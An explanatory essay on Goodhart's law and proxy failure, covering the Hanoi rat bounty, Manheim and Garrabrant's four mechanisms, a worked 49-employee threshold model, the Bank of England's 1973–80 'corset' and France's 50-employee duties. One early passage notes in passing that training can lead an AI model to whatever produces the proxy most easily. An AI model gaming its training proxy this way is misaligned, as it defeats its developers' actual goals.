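# Goodhart's law in institutions: how size, revenue and headcount thresholds are gamed

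## What a proxy is, and how it fails when someone optimises against it

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was thinking of banks and money, but it applies wherever a government, an employer or an AI developer attaches consequences to a number. Legislatures often do this with company size. One that wants large firms to consult their staff or file a yearly report has to define "large", and it usually does so by number of employees, revenue or total assets.

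Suppose a firm has 49 employees in a country where a set of legal duties begins at 50. It has enough orders to keep another worker busy, but hiring one would add only a little profit and trigger all the duties at once. So the owner turns the orders away, asks the existing staff to work longer, or finds someone to do the job who does not count as an employee. The official register still shows 49 employees, as it did last year, but the figure now partly reflects the legal threshold instead of just the number of people the firm needs.

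### Goal, proxy, regulator, agent

Biologists, economists and computer scientists have different names for this problem. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose a shared vocabulary in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. A *regulator* pursues a *goal*, the outcome it wants, by rewarding, punishing or selecting *agents*. Because it cannot base these decisions on the goal itself, it uses a *proxy*, some output or property of each agent that roughly tracks the goal.

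Their leading example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague offered money for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to all residents. Thousands of tails came in, but rats without tails then appeared around the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. After the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged. The colonial government was the regulator, the residents were the agents, tails were the proxy, and the goal was fewer rats.

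In the case of the firm with 49 employees, the regulator is the legislature, the agent is the firm and the proxy is headcount. The goal is presumably to place the duties on firms that can afford them and whose workers would benefit, but few statutes define it that precisely. 50 employees is a *threshold*, a value of the proxy at which duties or benefits change.

John and colleagues give three reasons for using a proxy instead of acting on the goal directly, and all of them apply to firms. First, regulators can reward only what they can observe. Nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats, and even a perfect census would not have shown whom to pay. Second, regulators cannot foresee everything that agents might do, so a proxy that looks sound today may have a flaw that nobody has yet had a reason to look for. Third, regulators have to choose. If a law either applies to a firm or does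 not, they must ultimately reduce whatever they know about that firm to a position on one scale.

An imperfect proxy can work well for years. Pressure towards what John and colleagues call *proxy failure* arises only when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer several ways to reach the same number. Some actions serve only the goal, some serve both the goal and the proxy, and some move only the proxy. Once money depends on the proxy, agents look for the easiest way to move it, which often does nothing for the goal. Under a bounty on rats, for example, breeding a rat takes less effort than catching a wild one. John and colleagues expect such shortcuts to become more likely as systems grow more complex, though they acknowledge that this part of their account still needs rigorous testing.

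John and colleagues note that agents can game a proxy without intending to. Where a regulator only selects among agents, as evolution does or as a training procedure does with an AI model, selection will sooner or later arrive at whatever produces the proxy most easily. Even when the agents are people, John and colleagues put the word "gamed" in scare quotes, because an agent who responds to an incentive is behaving rationally.

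Second, a pressure towards failure may never produce much failure. The term "proxy failure" deliberately echoes "market failure", which can describe a market that still partly works. Some proxies are hard to fake because they have a tight causal link to the goal. Others, such as school grades, inflate but may still carry information. A regulator may also tolerate some gap between the proxy and the goal. Some regulators are themselves under pressure, since a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing will lose ground to its competitors. John and colleagues expect failure to persist longest where regulators face few such constraints, as in some public institutions. A legislature seems to belong in that group, because it does not go bankrupt if it sets a threshold badly.

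### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, and they had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved closely with national income and hence with prices. Each central bank targeted the measure with the steadiest record. By 1975, Goodhart recalls in his short retrospective *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973 and 1974 could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

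Goodhart was then an adviser at the Bank of England, which had introduced a limit on bank growth, the "corset", in 1973. According to *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of him, he and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, had tried to show that the public's demand for money was predictable, but the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 spoiled the result. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. He meant this more or less as a joke, and in the retrospective he describes it as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

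Goodhart was warning about real patterns that policy can break, not coincidences that statisticians mistake for patterns. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might therefore restrict the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying. The pattern would vanish because it depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to change.

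A closely related idea in economics is the Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas. It holds that a government cannot use relationships observed under one policy to predict what will happen under another, because those relationships depend on how people behaved under the first. Steele finds Goodhart's law gloomier, because Lucas's critique still lets an analyst make predictions by building people's likely reactions into the model. The worked example later in this section does this on a very small scale. Goodhart thinks his law also covers the behaviour of the authorities, which the critique leaves out. Authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation of the figures by those they regulate.

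The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes, and arguably got there first, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Under Campbell's law, the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's evidence was, by his own admission, mostly anecdotal, but some of it is good. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, because votes decided jobs and money while the census figures had for decades decided very little. Soviet planners who set a nail factory's target by weight got large nails, and those who set it by number got small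 ones. The factory could meet either target without falsifying a figure, but it made the wrong nails, which is the second effect in Campbell's law.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and not from Goodhart. She was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. A year earlier, Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who collected the different versions, presents Strathern's as a restatement that followed Hoskin's. Strathern was concerned that the more everyone expects a student to get an upper second, the less that exam result reveals about the student.

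The older wording fits size thresholds better. A legislature that draws a line at 50 employees is sorting firms, not setting a target, and would be content for them to have 30 or 300. The line still puts pressure on headcount, because firms on one side of it have lower costs.

### Four mechanisms

A measure can stop working in quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which one has occurred. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. Their examples involve wind speeds, exam scores and cobras, but each mechanism also has a version involving firms.

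In **regressional** Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy selects for both the goal and the proxy's error, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a competition authority ranks firms by headcount to find those with the most market power. Near the top it will find some powerful firms, but also cleaning contractors with thousands of staff in a crowded trade. The contractors rank highly for reasons unrelated to market power.

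A small model gives the size of the effect. Let the proxy P be the goal G plus noise N, where G and N are independent of each other and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, so that zero stands for the average firm. For a firm whose proxy has the value p, the expected value of the goal is

E[G | P = p] = p × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If goal and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half: a firm four units above average on the proxy is, on average, only two units above average on the goal. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction rises to 0.8. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects, since no inexact measure can escape it.

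**Extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. A labour ministry might study firms with 10 to 200 employees, find that accidents rise steadily with headcount, and concentrate its inspectors on the country's largest firms. But firms with 20,000 employees may have their own safety departments and fewer accidents per worker than a firm of 150. Either the ministry fitted too simple a curve to too narrow a range, or different causes operate among the largest firms. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate sub-cases, and illustrate the second with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

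In the **causal** form, the regulator breaks the link between the proxy and the goal by intervening. Suppose larger firms in a country are more productive because good managers make firms both grow and become more productive. The government sees the correlation and subsidises hiring. Headcounts rise but management stays the same, so size no longer indicates productivity. The correlation would have worked well enough if the government had only used it to select existing large firms, for instance to award contracts.

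In **adversarial** failure, the link between the proxy and the goal breaks because an agent acts on it for its own purposes. In one form, the agent knows which number the regulator will look at and prepares for it in advance, without needing any reward from the regulator. In the other, the regulator creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *cobra effect*, after a (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. They write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored or assumed was fixed, and changes it. The firm of 49 fits this description closely. It used to care only about profit, the law gave it a reason to care about headcount too, and it discovered that the form of a worker's contract affects headcount.

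Two of the criticisms in the forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which responds to an earlier version of the scheme by Garrabrant, bear on institutions. The first is that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. Height predicts skill at basketball imperfectly, so the tallest person will probably not be the best player. But height was an imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and selection makes it no worse. Players who are seven feet tall are still better on average than players who are six foot three. The formula above supports this, because the fraction does not depend on p or on whether anyone is using the proxy for control, so no regularity has collapsed. The critic would rather keep the name for failures beyond this irreducible error.

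That seems right as a reading of Goodhart, whose point was that the totals failed *after* central banks chose them. Manheim and Garrabrant hardly dispute it, conceding in a footnote that the categories do not match what the original authors discussed. The regressional effect still belongs in any audit of a threshold, because it is the harm a badly chosen proxy does before any firm has reacted. An investigator who overlooks it will blame gaming for mistakes that came before it.

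The other complaint is that "adversarial" covers too much. A firm that turns away orders, a firm that lies on a form and a firm that splits in two would all count as adversarial, although they do different kinds of damage and call for different remedies. Manheim, replying beneath the post, agreed that this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. Nearly everything that happens at a size threshold falls into it, and a worked example is the easiest way to separate the different cases.

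### One threshold, worked through

The same post gives a compact case of a badly shaped incentive: a tax of 10% on the whole of a person's income up to some limit, and of 15% on the whole of it above. Put the limit at €50,000. Someone who earns exactly that keeps €45,000. Someone who earns one euro more keeps about €42,501, and would have to earn roughly €52,941 to be as well off as before. Economists call such a threshold a *notch*: the total cost jumps at the line, so that crossing by a single unit is expensive. (Ordinary tax brackets avoid the jump by charging the higher rate only on the part of income above the line.)

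The duties that begin at 50 employees also create a notch. Suppose every firm has a natural size n, the headcount it would choose without the law. Moving away from that size costs the firm €100 a year times the square of the number of workers added or given up. Giving up one worker costs €100, because the last worker hired brought in barely more than he cost, while giving up ten costs €10,000. The duties cost a flat €10,000 a year. These figures are invented, and they assume that all firms face the same costs, which real firms do not.

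A firm with a natural size of 50 can stay at 49 for €100 and save €10,000, so it does. A firm with a natural size of 58 has to give up nine workers, which costs €8,100, and it still comes out ahead. At 59, the cost of staying at 49 equals the saving. At 60, the cost would be €12,100, so the firm grows to 60 and takes on the duties.

With one firm at each natural size from 49 to 58, the register would show ten firms at 49 and none from 50 to 58. This pile-up on the favourable side of a threshold is called *bunching*. Nine firms would have escaped the duties, and 45 jobs would have gone. In real data, a few firms would remain just above the threshold, since some find it harder than others to shrink or pay less attention to the law.

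Now suppose the firms can also hide workers by paying them in cash and leaving them off the return. This costs €500 per worker, counting the trouble and the risk of a fine. Each firm can shrink or hide workers, but not both.

| Natural size | Shrink to 49 (€ thousand) | Report 49 (€ thousand) | Comply (€ thousand) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | shrink |
| 53 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 10 | shrink |
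| 54 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | tie: shrink or hide |
| 55 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10 | hide |
| 60 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 10 | hide |
| 68 | 36.1 | 9.5 | 10 | hide |
| 69 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 10 | tie: hide or comply |
| 70 | 44.1 | 10.5 | 10 | comply |

Firms with a natural size of 50 to 53 shrink, those from 55 to 68 hide workers, and those of 70 and above comply. Shrinking wins close to the line because the first few workers are cheap to do without. Further out the squared cost climbs quickly and the flat price per hidden worker becomes the better bargain. (A firm free to combine the two would give up two or three workers and hide the rest.)

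The first of these reactions is a *real response*, in which the agent changes its actual size or activity to get a better number. The second is *misreporting*, in which the agent changes only the reported number. They do different harm. When firms can hide workers, at least 19 escape the duties, up from nine, so the law misses its goal by more. But the number of lost jobs falls from 45 to between 10 and 15, depending on what the firm of 54 does. If a regulator eliminated false returns in this example, the law would cover more firms but some jobs would be lost, because several of the firms that now hide workers would go back to shrinking.

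A single incentive can easily both corrupt an indicator and distort the activity being measured, the two effects that Campbell's law describes. The forum post quotes the case of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, where bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the earnings statements and to favour short-term gains over long-term profit.

Another option is *restructuring*, which means moving the activity somewhere the rule does not count. The owner of a firm of 80 people can set up a second company and put 40 in each, take on agency staff, or let some contracts lapse the week before the counting date. Every return is truthful and nobody's work changes much, which is why restructuring is often legal where misreporting is not.

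Splitting a firm also differs in its costs, since lawyers and a second set of accounts might come to €6,000 a year however many people the new company employs. With that option added to the example, firms with 50 to 53 workers still shrink and those with 55 to 60 still hide workers, but every firm with 62 to 98 now splits in two. The notch had seemed to lose firms only up to 58 workers, but it now loses them up to 98, unless the law counts both companies as one.

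All of these firms look much the same in the regulator's register. Each appears as one or more companies with fewer than 50 employees, and those that shrank or hid workers appear at exactly 49. The number of firms at 49 is therefore a poor measure of how many jobs were lost because of the threshold, and the French evidence on firms near 50 employees has this problem. To tell the responses apart, an investigator needs a second source that the firm did not prepare with the threshold in mind, such as payroll records to compare with the declared headcount, or a register of owners that shows whether two companies with 40 employees each are under the same control.

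## The Bank of England's limit on bank growth, 1973 to 1980

Three times between December 1973 and June 1980, the Bank of England limited how fast banks in the United Kingdom could take in interest-bearing deposits. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest, and the required share rose with the size of the excess. The supplementary special deposits scheme, as it was officially called, became known as the corset. Goodhart's memoir *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) credits the nickname to Gilbert Wood, who had in mind a garment that conceals flab.

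### Money and lending in 1973

Until 1971 the authorities capped bank lending, and the large retail banks, known as clearing banks, fixed their interest rates through a cartel. A reform in September 1971 ended both, and the banks began to compete. In 1973 their lending to the private sector grew by 33%. M3, a broad measure of money that includes large interest-bearing deposits, grew by 28%, while the narrow measure M1 grew by little more than 5%. These figures come from *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, the Bank of England's 1982 review.

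The banks had little control over this growth in the short run, because a company with an agreed overdraft could draw on it whenever it liked. The bank then had to find the money, usually by bidding for large deposits in the wholesale market. Overdraft rates moved more slowly than wholesale rates, so at times a large company could borrow on its overdraft, deposit the money at a higher rate and keep the difference. This "round-tripping" added to both lending and M3 without anyone spending more. Goodhart still thinks that much of the growth in M3 was artificial and mattered little to the real economy.

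Goodhart's law arose from the effects of the 1971 reform rather than from the corset. His 1975 paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), starts with that reform, after which statistical relations between money, incomes and interest rates broke down. Under the cartel, the gap between the rates banks charged and the rates they paid had been constant, so past data could not show what would happen if it narrowed. When it narrowed after 1971, companies had less reason to pay their bills out of deposits instead of borrowing, and over six months of 1973 M3 grew by about £1 billion more than officials had forecast. M1 stayed close to its predicted path. The corset illustrates the law differently, because it was a rule that banks could respond to directly.

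### Why deposits and not loans

The usual remedy was to raise interest rates, but the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted to avoid further increases. On 15 November 1973 his chancellor wrote to the Bank's Governor asking for another way to slow monetary growth. Goodhart had a paper ready by 19 November. It compared four controls: a ceiling on lending, a levy on additional lending, a cap on the interest rates banks could offer depositors, and a levy on additional interest-bearing deposits.

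He recommended the levy on deposits, partly because bidding for deposits had caused the problem. Limits on lending were flawed because banks could not easily go back on overdrafts they had already granted, ministers would want exemptions for favoured borrowers such as exporters, and nobody could trace how borrowers used the money. A ceiling on private lending might not even slow M3, since banks could hold more government debt instead, and the Bank's own research had found no effect on M3 from earlier ceilings.

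The levy applied only to interest-bearing deposits because a bank can stop bidding for those but cannot refuse money paid into a current account. Ideally it would have covered only wholesale deposits, but these were too hard to identify. The Bank already collected figures for banks' total "eligible liabilities", roughly the sterling funds they had available to lend, and for the part that bore no interest. It could subtract the second figure from the first to get a usable proxy.

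Goodhart predicted that this would have a "mainly cosmetic effect" and do little to restrain the economy, because most borrowers the banks turned away would find credit elsewhere. He wrote that the apparent purpose was to make the monetary statistics look better. In the memoir he calls the paper deeply cynical and one of the highlights of his career.

Whether the scheme failed depends on what its goal was. *Credit control*, the Bank of England's public explanation of the new scheme, gave the goal as restraining monetary expansion, including new lending, without an unacceptable rise in interest rates. Lending that moved out of the statistics defeated the scheme by that standard, but helped it succeed if the goal was a lower figure for M3.

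### The rules, and one bank's penalty

Each time, the Bank measured the growth of a bank's interest-bearing eligible liabilities by comparing their three-month moving average with their average over a set base period.

| Announced | Ended | Base period | Growth free of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | February 1975 | October to December 1973 | 8% over six months, then 1½% a month |
| November 1976 | August 1977 | August to October 1976 | 3% over six months, then ½% a month |
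| June 1978 | June 1980 | November 1977 to April 1978 | 4% up to August–October 1978, then 1% a month |

From November 1974 a bank had to deposit 5% of any excess up to three percentage points, 25% of the next two points and 50% of anything beyond that. Before then, the 25% band had begun at one point and the 50% band at three. Banks with less than £3 million of these liabilities were exempt, and the Bank later raised this limit to £5 million and then to £10 million.

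Take a bank with a base of £100 million in the third period. The monthly 1% was a percentage of the base and did not compound, and by August to October 1979 the limit had reached 116% of the base, as the Bank of England's *Credit control notices* (1979) confirm. Suppose the bank's average for those months was £124 million. It had grown by 24% when 16% was allowed, so its excess was eight percentage points, or £8 million:

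- 5% of the first £3 million is £150,000.
- 25% of the next £2 million is £500,000.
- 50% of the last £3 million is £1.5 million.

The bank therefore had to lodge £2.15 million in November. It would get the money back if its deposits fell to the permitted level, so the penalty was the interest it lost in the meantime. This could still be severe on an additional deposit. If the bank paid 14% on the deposit and had to lodge half of it, the half it could lend cost 28%. In the 25% band the equivalent cost was 18.7%, and in the 5% band it was 14.7%.

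A bank that crossed the limit by £100 had to lodge £5. The limit was therefore not a notch, and a bank had no reason to stay just below it as the firm with 49 employees did. The Bank of England also avoided a notch at £10 million, the size below which small banks were exempt. Under its *Credit control notices* (1978), a bank that reached that size received a base high enough to put it at the limit, not over it.

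### Ways round the limit

The main ways round the corset did not require banks to file false returns. Banks could restructure to reduce the deposits that counted, and one method took little more than relabelling. Banks lent cash to discount houses, specialised London firms that invested in short-term bills. Loans repayable on demand counted towards the reserve assets that every bank had to hold. If a bank gave up the right to immediate repayment, the loan no longer counted as a reserve asset, but the bank could subtract it from its deposits under the corset. The discount house could then use the money to buy bills from the bank. This worked until the banks ran out of spare reserve assets or the houses reached a limit tied to their capital. According to the Bank of England's 1982 review, banks paid significant penalties only when both limits were close.

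The best-documented route was the "bill leak". Normally, a bank would fund a £1 million loan to a company by taking in a £1 million deposit. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill, a promise to pay £1 million in, say, three months. The bank guaranteed the bill, and an investor who might otherwise have held a deposit at the bank bought it. The company got its money, the investor had an asset about as safe and as easy to sell as a bank's certificate of deposit, and the bank still stood to lose if the company failed. But because the bank had only given a guarantee, the transaction did not count towards the corset's limit or appear in the money supply figures. Economists use the term *disintermediation* for business that is essentially banking but takes place outside the banks' balance sheets.

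The Bank estimated the value of such bills held outside the banking system:

| Corset period | At or near the start | Later in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First | £350 million | £500 million (end) |
| Second | £320 million | £430 million (peak) |
| Third | £710 million | nearly £2,700 million (peak) |

The total fell to £150 million between the corset's second and third periods, and to below £500 million after its final abolition. This rise and fall is good evidence that the corset caused most of the leak, although strong demand for credit in 1979 and 1980 must have added to it.

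By then the leak was large enough to affect whether the government appeared to be meeting its monetary target. Since December 1976 it had published targets for sterling M3, which covers notes, coin and UK residents' sterling deposits. In the year to April 1980 sterling M3 grew by between 10% and 11%, within a target range of 7% to 11%. The growth figures in the Bank of England's *Report and accounts 1980* (1980) imply a total of roughly £57 billion, so the bills at their peak equalled nearly 5% of it. Adding their increase over about the same year would put growth at 14% or more, well above the target range. The Bank acknowledged in that report that the recorded figures significantly understated the growth of credit.

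The Bank could have brought the bills under the corset, but it feared that borrowers would move to channels it could not measure, such as companies lending directly to one another, or large firms issuing bills without a bank's guarantee and passing the money on to their suppliers. Lending through bills could at least be measured. Analysts estimated it from published data and calculated an "adjusted sterling M3", and from September 1979 the Bank published the figures itself. The official number was therefore still informative to anyone who knew to correct it.

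Banks could also get round the limit by timing their business. Some smaller banks may have persuaded customers to borrow from a clearing bank for a few days around the monthly reporting date. Between July 1977 and June 1978, when the corset was off, interest-bearing eligible liabilities grew by 21% and sterling M3 by only 14%, apparently in part because banks issued certificates of deposit to raise the base from which their growth would be measured if the corset returned. The Bank responded by backdating the third base period to begin seven months before the announcement. In 1973 it had hoped that the threat of the corset would make banks more cautious between the periods when it applied.

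The exemption for small banks also let some growth escape the limit. These banks grew disproportionately fast in the third period. Because the Bank calculated penalties for each bank separately, a banking group could apparently shift some business to an exempt member.

After exchange controls ended in October 1979, a British company could deposit sterling with a bank abroad, and another could borrow it there. The Governor asked banks in the United Kingdom not to evade the corset in this way, but he had no authority over foreign banks' offices overseas. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The 1981 Budget*, an account based on government archives, the authorities extended the corset for six months that November despite obvious doubts about whether it still worked. But UK companies' and individuals' measured business with the offshore sterling market rose by only around £0.6 billion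 after the controls were relaxed, much less than the bill leak.

### What the corset achieved

The corset changed how banks behaved. In a December 1973 circular responding to the announcement, Barclays told branch managers to cut lending limits by 10% for property companies, financial firms and households, but allowed limits for industry, agriculture and construction to rise by 5% (Aikman, Bush and Taylor, 2016, *Monetary Versus Macroprudential Policies*). In all three periods, wholesale deposit rates tended to fall relative to the banks' base rates, which made round-tripping less profitable. The Bank concluded in 1982 that the scheme had largely achieved its original purpose of containing wholesale deposits and inhibiting round-tripping.

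It is hard to establish how much of the restraint came from the corset. Each activation came with other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts. Banks paid few penalties before late 1979, but for much of that time they had little need to exceed the limit, because demand for credit weakened in both the first and second periods. Aikman and colleagues find that British credit controls reduced bank lending, but their main estimates stop before the 1971 reform and so exclude the corset.

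The third period was a harder test because demand for credit stayed high. By February 1980, 22 banks had lodged £104 million. On 26 March the Bank announced that the scheme would end in June, and some banks may then have decided to pay the penalty for a few months to protect their market share. The last payment cost them little because, under the Bank of England's *Credit control notice* (1980), they would lodge it on 14 July and get it back on 11 August. In July, 47 banks lodged £456 million.

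The Bank thought that a temporary control could have a real effect, because borrowers and lenders need time and money to set up new channels. A lasting control gives them that time. The third corset ran for two years, longer than either of the others, and the bill leak was far larger.

### After abolition

When the corset ended in June 1980, business quickly returned to the banks. In the month to mid-July, their interest-bearing eligible liabilities rose by about 14% and the bill leak shrank by £1 billion. Sterling M3 grew by more than 5% in that month and by more than 7% over three months. A broader measure that already included the bills grew by only 4% to 5% over the same three months, which suggests that a good part of the jump in sterling M3 was existing credit being counted again.

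The authorities had not expected so large a rise and could not tell how much of it was new. In August the Governor admitted to the chancellor that sterling M3 "had grown grotesquely". The target was still 7% to 11% in December, when Nigel Lawson, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that underlying growth in the current target period was probably around 20% a year, though he warned that estimates of the distortion were inherently unreliable (Hansard, 1980).

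## France's rules for firms with 50 or more employees

Business owners and labour lawyers in France regard 50 employees as the size at which employing people becomes markedly more expensive. The threshold is a notch, meaning that a firm's costs jump when it reaches 50 employees because new legal duties apply. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns, and economists have used that spike to estimate what the duties cost the country. Later work with payroll records suggests that many firms reporting 49 employees have more.

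### What starts at 50

The duties changed little between 2000 and 2015. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, list them in detail, and the main ones were these:

| Area | What a firm had to do |
|---|---|
| Works council | Hold elections, provide a room and a budget of 0.2% of payroll, and give each elected member 20 paid hours a month |
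| Health and safety | Set up a committee that included a doctor and elected staff |
| Unions | Accept a wider choice of union representatives |
| Profit sharing | Pay staff part of any profit above 5% of the firm's equity |
| Redundancies | Draw up a plan to save jobs before dismissing ten or more people within 30 days |
| Reporting | Send the authorities details of all employment contracts every month |
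| Older workers | Hold a formal career review after each worker's 45th birthday (2009 to 2014) |

Profit sharing could be expensive. The default formula gave staff half of the profit above 5% of equity, multiplied by the share of wages in value added. A firm with €1 million of equity, a profit of €300,000 and wages equal to 60% of value added would have owed its staff €75,000.

The labour code had its own rules for counting employees, which counted part-time workers in proportion to their hours and excluded apprentices and people standing in for absent colleagues. Once this count had reached 50 in any 12 of the previous 36 months, a firm had a year to set up a works council. Profit sharing was compulsory if the count reached 50 in at least six months of one financial year.

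Tax returns use a different headcount, the average number of staff on the last day of each quarter. Only two accounting duties depended on this figure, and they began at 51 employees rather than 50. Declaring 49 employees on its tax return therefore gave a firm no legal relief from the duties in the table.

### Inferring a cost from the sizes of firms

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, nevertheless used mainly the tax headcounts to estimate what the duties cost. They built on a 1978 model by Robert Lucas in which people differ in their ability to manage. The most able run firms and everyone else works for them. A manager of ability α with n workers produces αn^θ. The exponent θ, which is 0.8 in the main estimates, is less than one because a manager's attention is limited, so each additional worker adds less than the one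 before.

The duties enter as an extra cost of labour. If w is the wage, the manager's profit is

αn^θ − wn with 49 workers or fewer, and

αn^θ − τwn − F with 50 or more.

Here τ − 1 is the extra cost per worker as a share of the wage, and F is a cost that does not depend on size. Because τ applies to the whole payroll, hiring the 50th worker makes the other 49 more expensive too.

Each manager hires until one more worker would add no more than he costs. Managers of modest ability reach that point before 50. Very able ones want firms so large that they put up with the duties, though they hire somewhat fewer people than they otherwise would. In between are managers who would have run a firm of 52 or 55 and stop at 49 instead. The marginal manager, with ability α_r, is indifferent between stopping at 49 and jumping to a larger size n_r:

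α_r 49^θ − 49w = α_r n_r^θ − τwn_r − F.

The left side is the firm's profit with 49 employees, and the right side is its profit with n_r employees after paying for the duties. As in the earlier example with invented costs, no firm chooses a size between the two.

To turn this into an estimate, Garicano and colleagues need to know how many firms of each size France would have without the duties. They assume a power law, in which the number of firms with n workers is proportional to n^−β. Economists have found this pattern in many countries, and it forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Garicano and colleagues put β at 1.8, so firms with 40 workers would be about three and a half times as common as firms with 80.

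The duties should distort the line in a recognisable way. There should be a bulge at 49 and a gap between 50 and n_r. Beyond the gap the line should resume at a lower level, because every firm there is smaller than it would otherwise have been. This lasting drop reveals τ, since a fixed cost alone would produce a bulge and a gap but no drop. The line falls by the factor

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

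which is τ^−4 when β is 1.8 and θ is 0.8. An extra labour cost of 2.3% would therefore leave about 9% fewer firms at each size beyond the gap than the original line predicts. Once τ is known, the indifference condition gives F.

The pattern is less sharp in real tax returns, where the bulge begins at about 46 workers and some firms fall in the gap. Garicano and colleagues attribute this to random error in measured employment, partly because the tax headcount differs from the counts that trigger the duties.

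### A 2.3% tax on labour

They fitted the model to the tax returns of 41,067 manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 workers in 2000. The gap ended at about 59 workers, and the drop beyond it implied a cost equal to a 2.3% tax on labour. In other industries the figure ranged from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport. These estimates depend heavily on θ, which they took from earlier studies for their main estimate. The implied tax is 5.9% if θ is 0.5 and 0.7% if θ is 0.9, although the model fits the data less well with θ at 0.9.

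The estimated fixed cost F is negative, at minus 94% of one worker's annual wage. The duties still cost a firm money overall, about €6,700 a year at 50 workers and €14,000 at 59. But a 2.3% tax alone would produce a larger bulge at 49 than the one observed, which implies that firms also gain something by reaching 50. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the records firms have to keep help them run the business better. Alternatively, part of the drop beyond 50 may be unrelated to the duties.

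They then used the model to compare France with an imaginary France without the duties:

| Effect of the duties | Wages fully flexible | Wages partly rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' spending on the duties | 1.3% of GDP | 1.3% of GDP |
| Lost output | 0.02% of GDP | 2.1% of GDP |
| Total loss | 1.3% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Workers' expected pay | −1.8% | −3.9% |
| Profits of small firms | +7.2% | +5.0% |
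| Profits of large firms | −1.2% | −3.3% |

Small firms gain because large ones hire less, which lowers wages. If wages can fall far enough, small firms take on nearly all the workers large firms no longer hire, and output hardly changes. Otherwise, some of those workers become unemployed.

The estimated 3.4% loss depends on how rigid wages are. Garicano and colleagues assumed that wages fall by 70% as much as they would in a fully flexible market. They chose 70% because the duties then cause 2.6 percentage points of unemployment, which is the entire difference between structural unemployment in France and in the United States. Rules for firms with 50 or more employees probably don't explain all of that difference. However, two other ways of estimating rigidity, one based on the French minimum wage and one on the finance ministry's own model, gave losses of 3.7% and 4.0%. When they allowed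 firms to replace workers with machines, the loss fell to 2.5%.

Another objection to the 1.3% figure is that it counts everything firms spend on the duties as waste. If employees valued works councils and safety committees, they might accept lower pay in firms that had them, but Garicano and colleagues found no dip in wages above 50 employees. They acknowledge, however, that their figures omit wider benefits, such as savings in public healthcare if the committees prevent accidents.

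François Gourio and Nicolas Roys also used this threshold in a 2014 study, which modelled the duties as a cost that a firm pays once, when it first crosses the line. Garicano and colleagues object that, under that model, firms that had been above 50 within the previous five years would have no reason to stop at 49, yet many did.

*The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that a smaller share of firms innovate just below the threshold, and that firms there respond to higher demand with less innovation than other firms do. An earlier version (2021) estimated that the duties reduce innovation in France by about 5.4%, a loss equivalent to 2.2% of consumption. Only incremental innovation fell. A small improvement may take a firm just past 50 employees, where the duties outweigh the gain, whereas a radical one can make it grow enough to justify them.

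### The spike disappears in payroll records

French employers also report every employee to the social security system, with dates, hours and pay, because pensions and other benefits depend on this information. These returns are harder to manipulate than a single headcount. Employers face heavy fines for errors in the returns, and since 2006 payroll software has had to produce them automatically (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*).

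Askenazy and colleagues used these records to calculate the headcount that each firm should have put on its tax return, which is the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter of the firm's own financial year, rounded down. The spike at 49 disappeared. It was also absent when they counted full-time equivalents, which is closer to the labour code's method.

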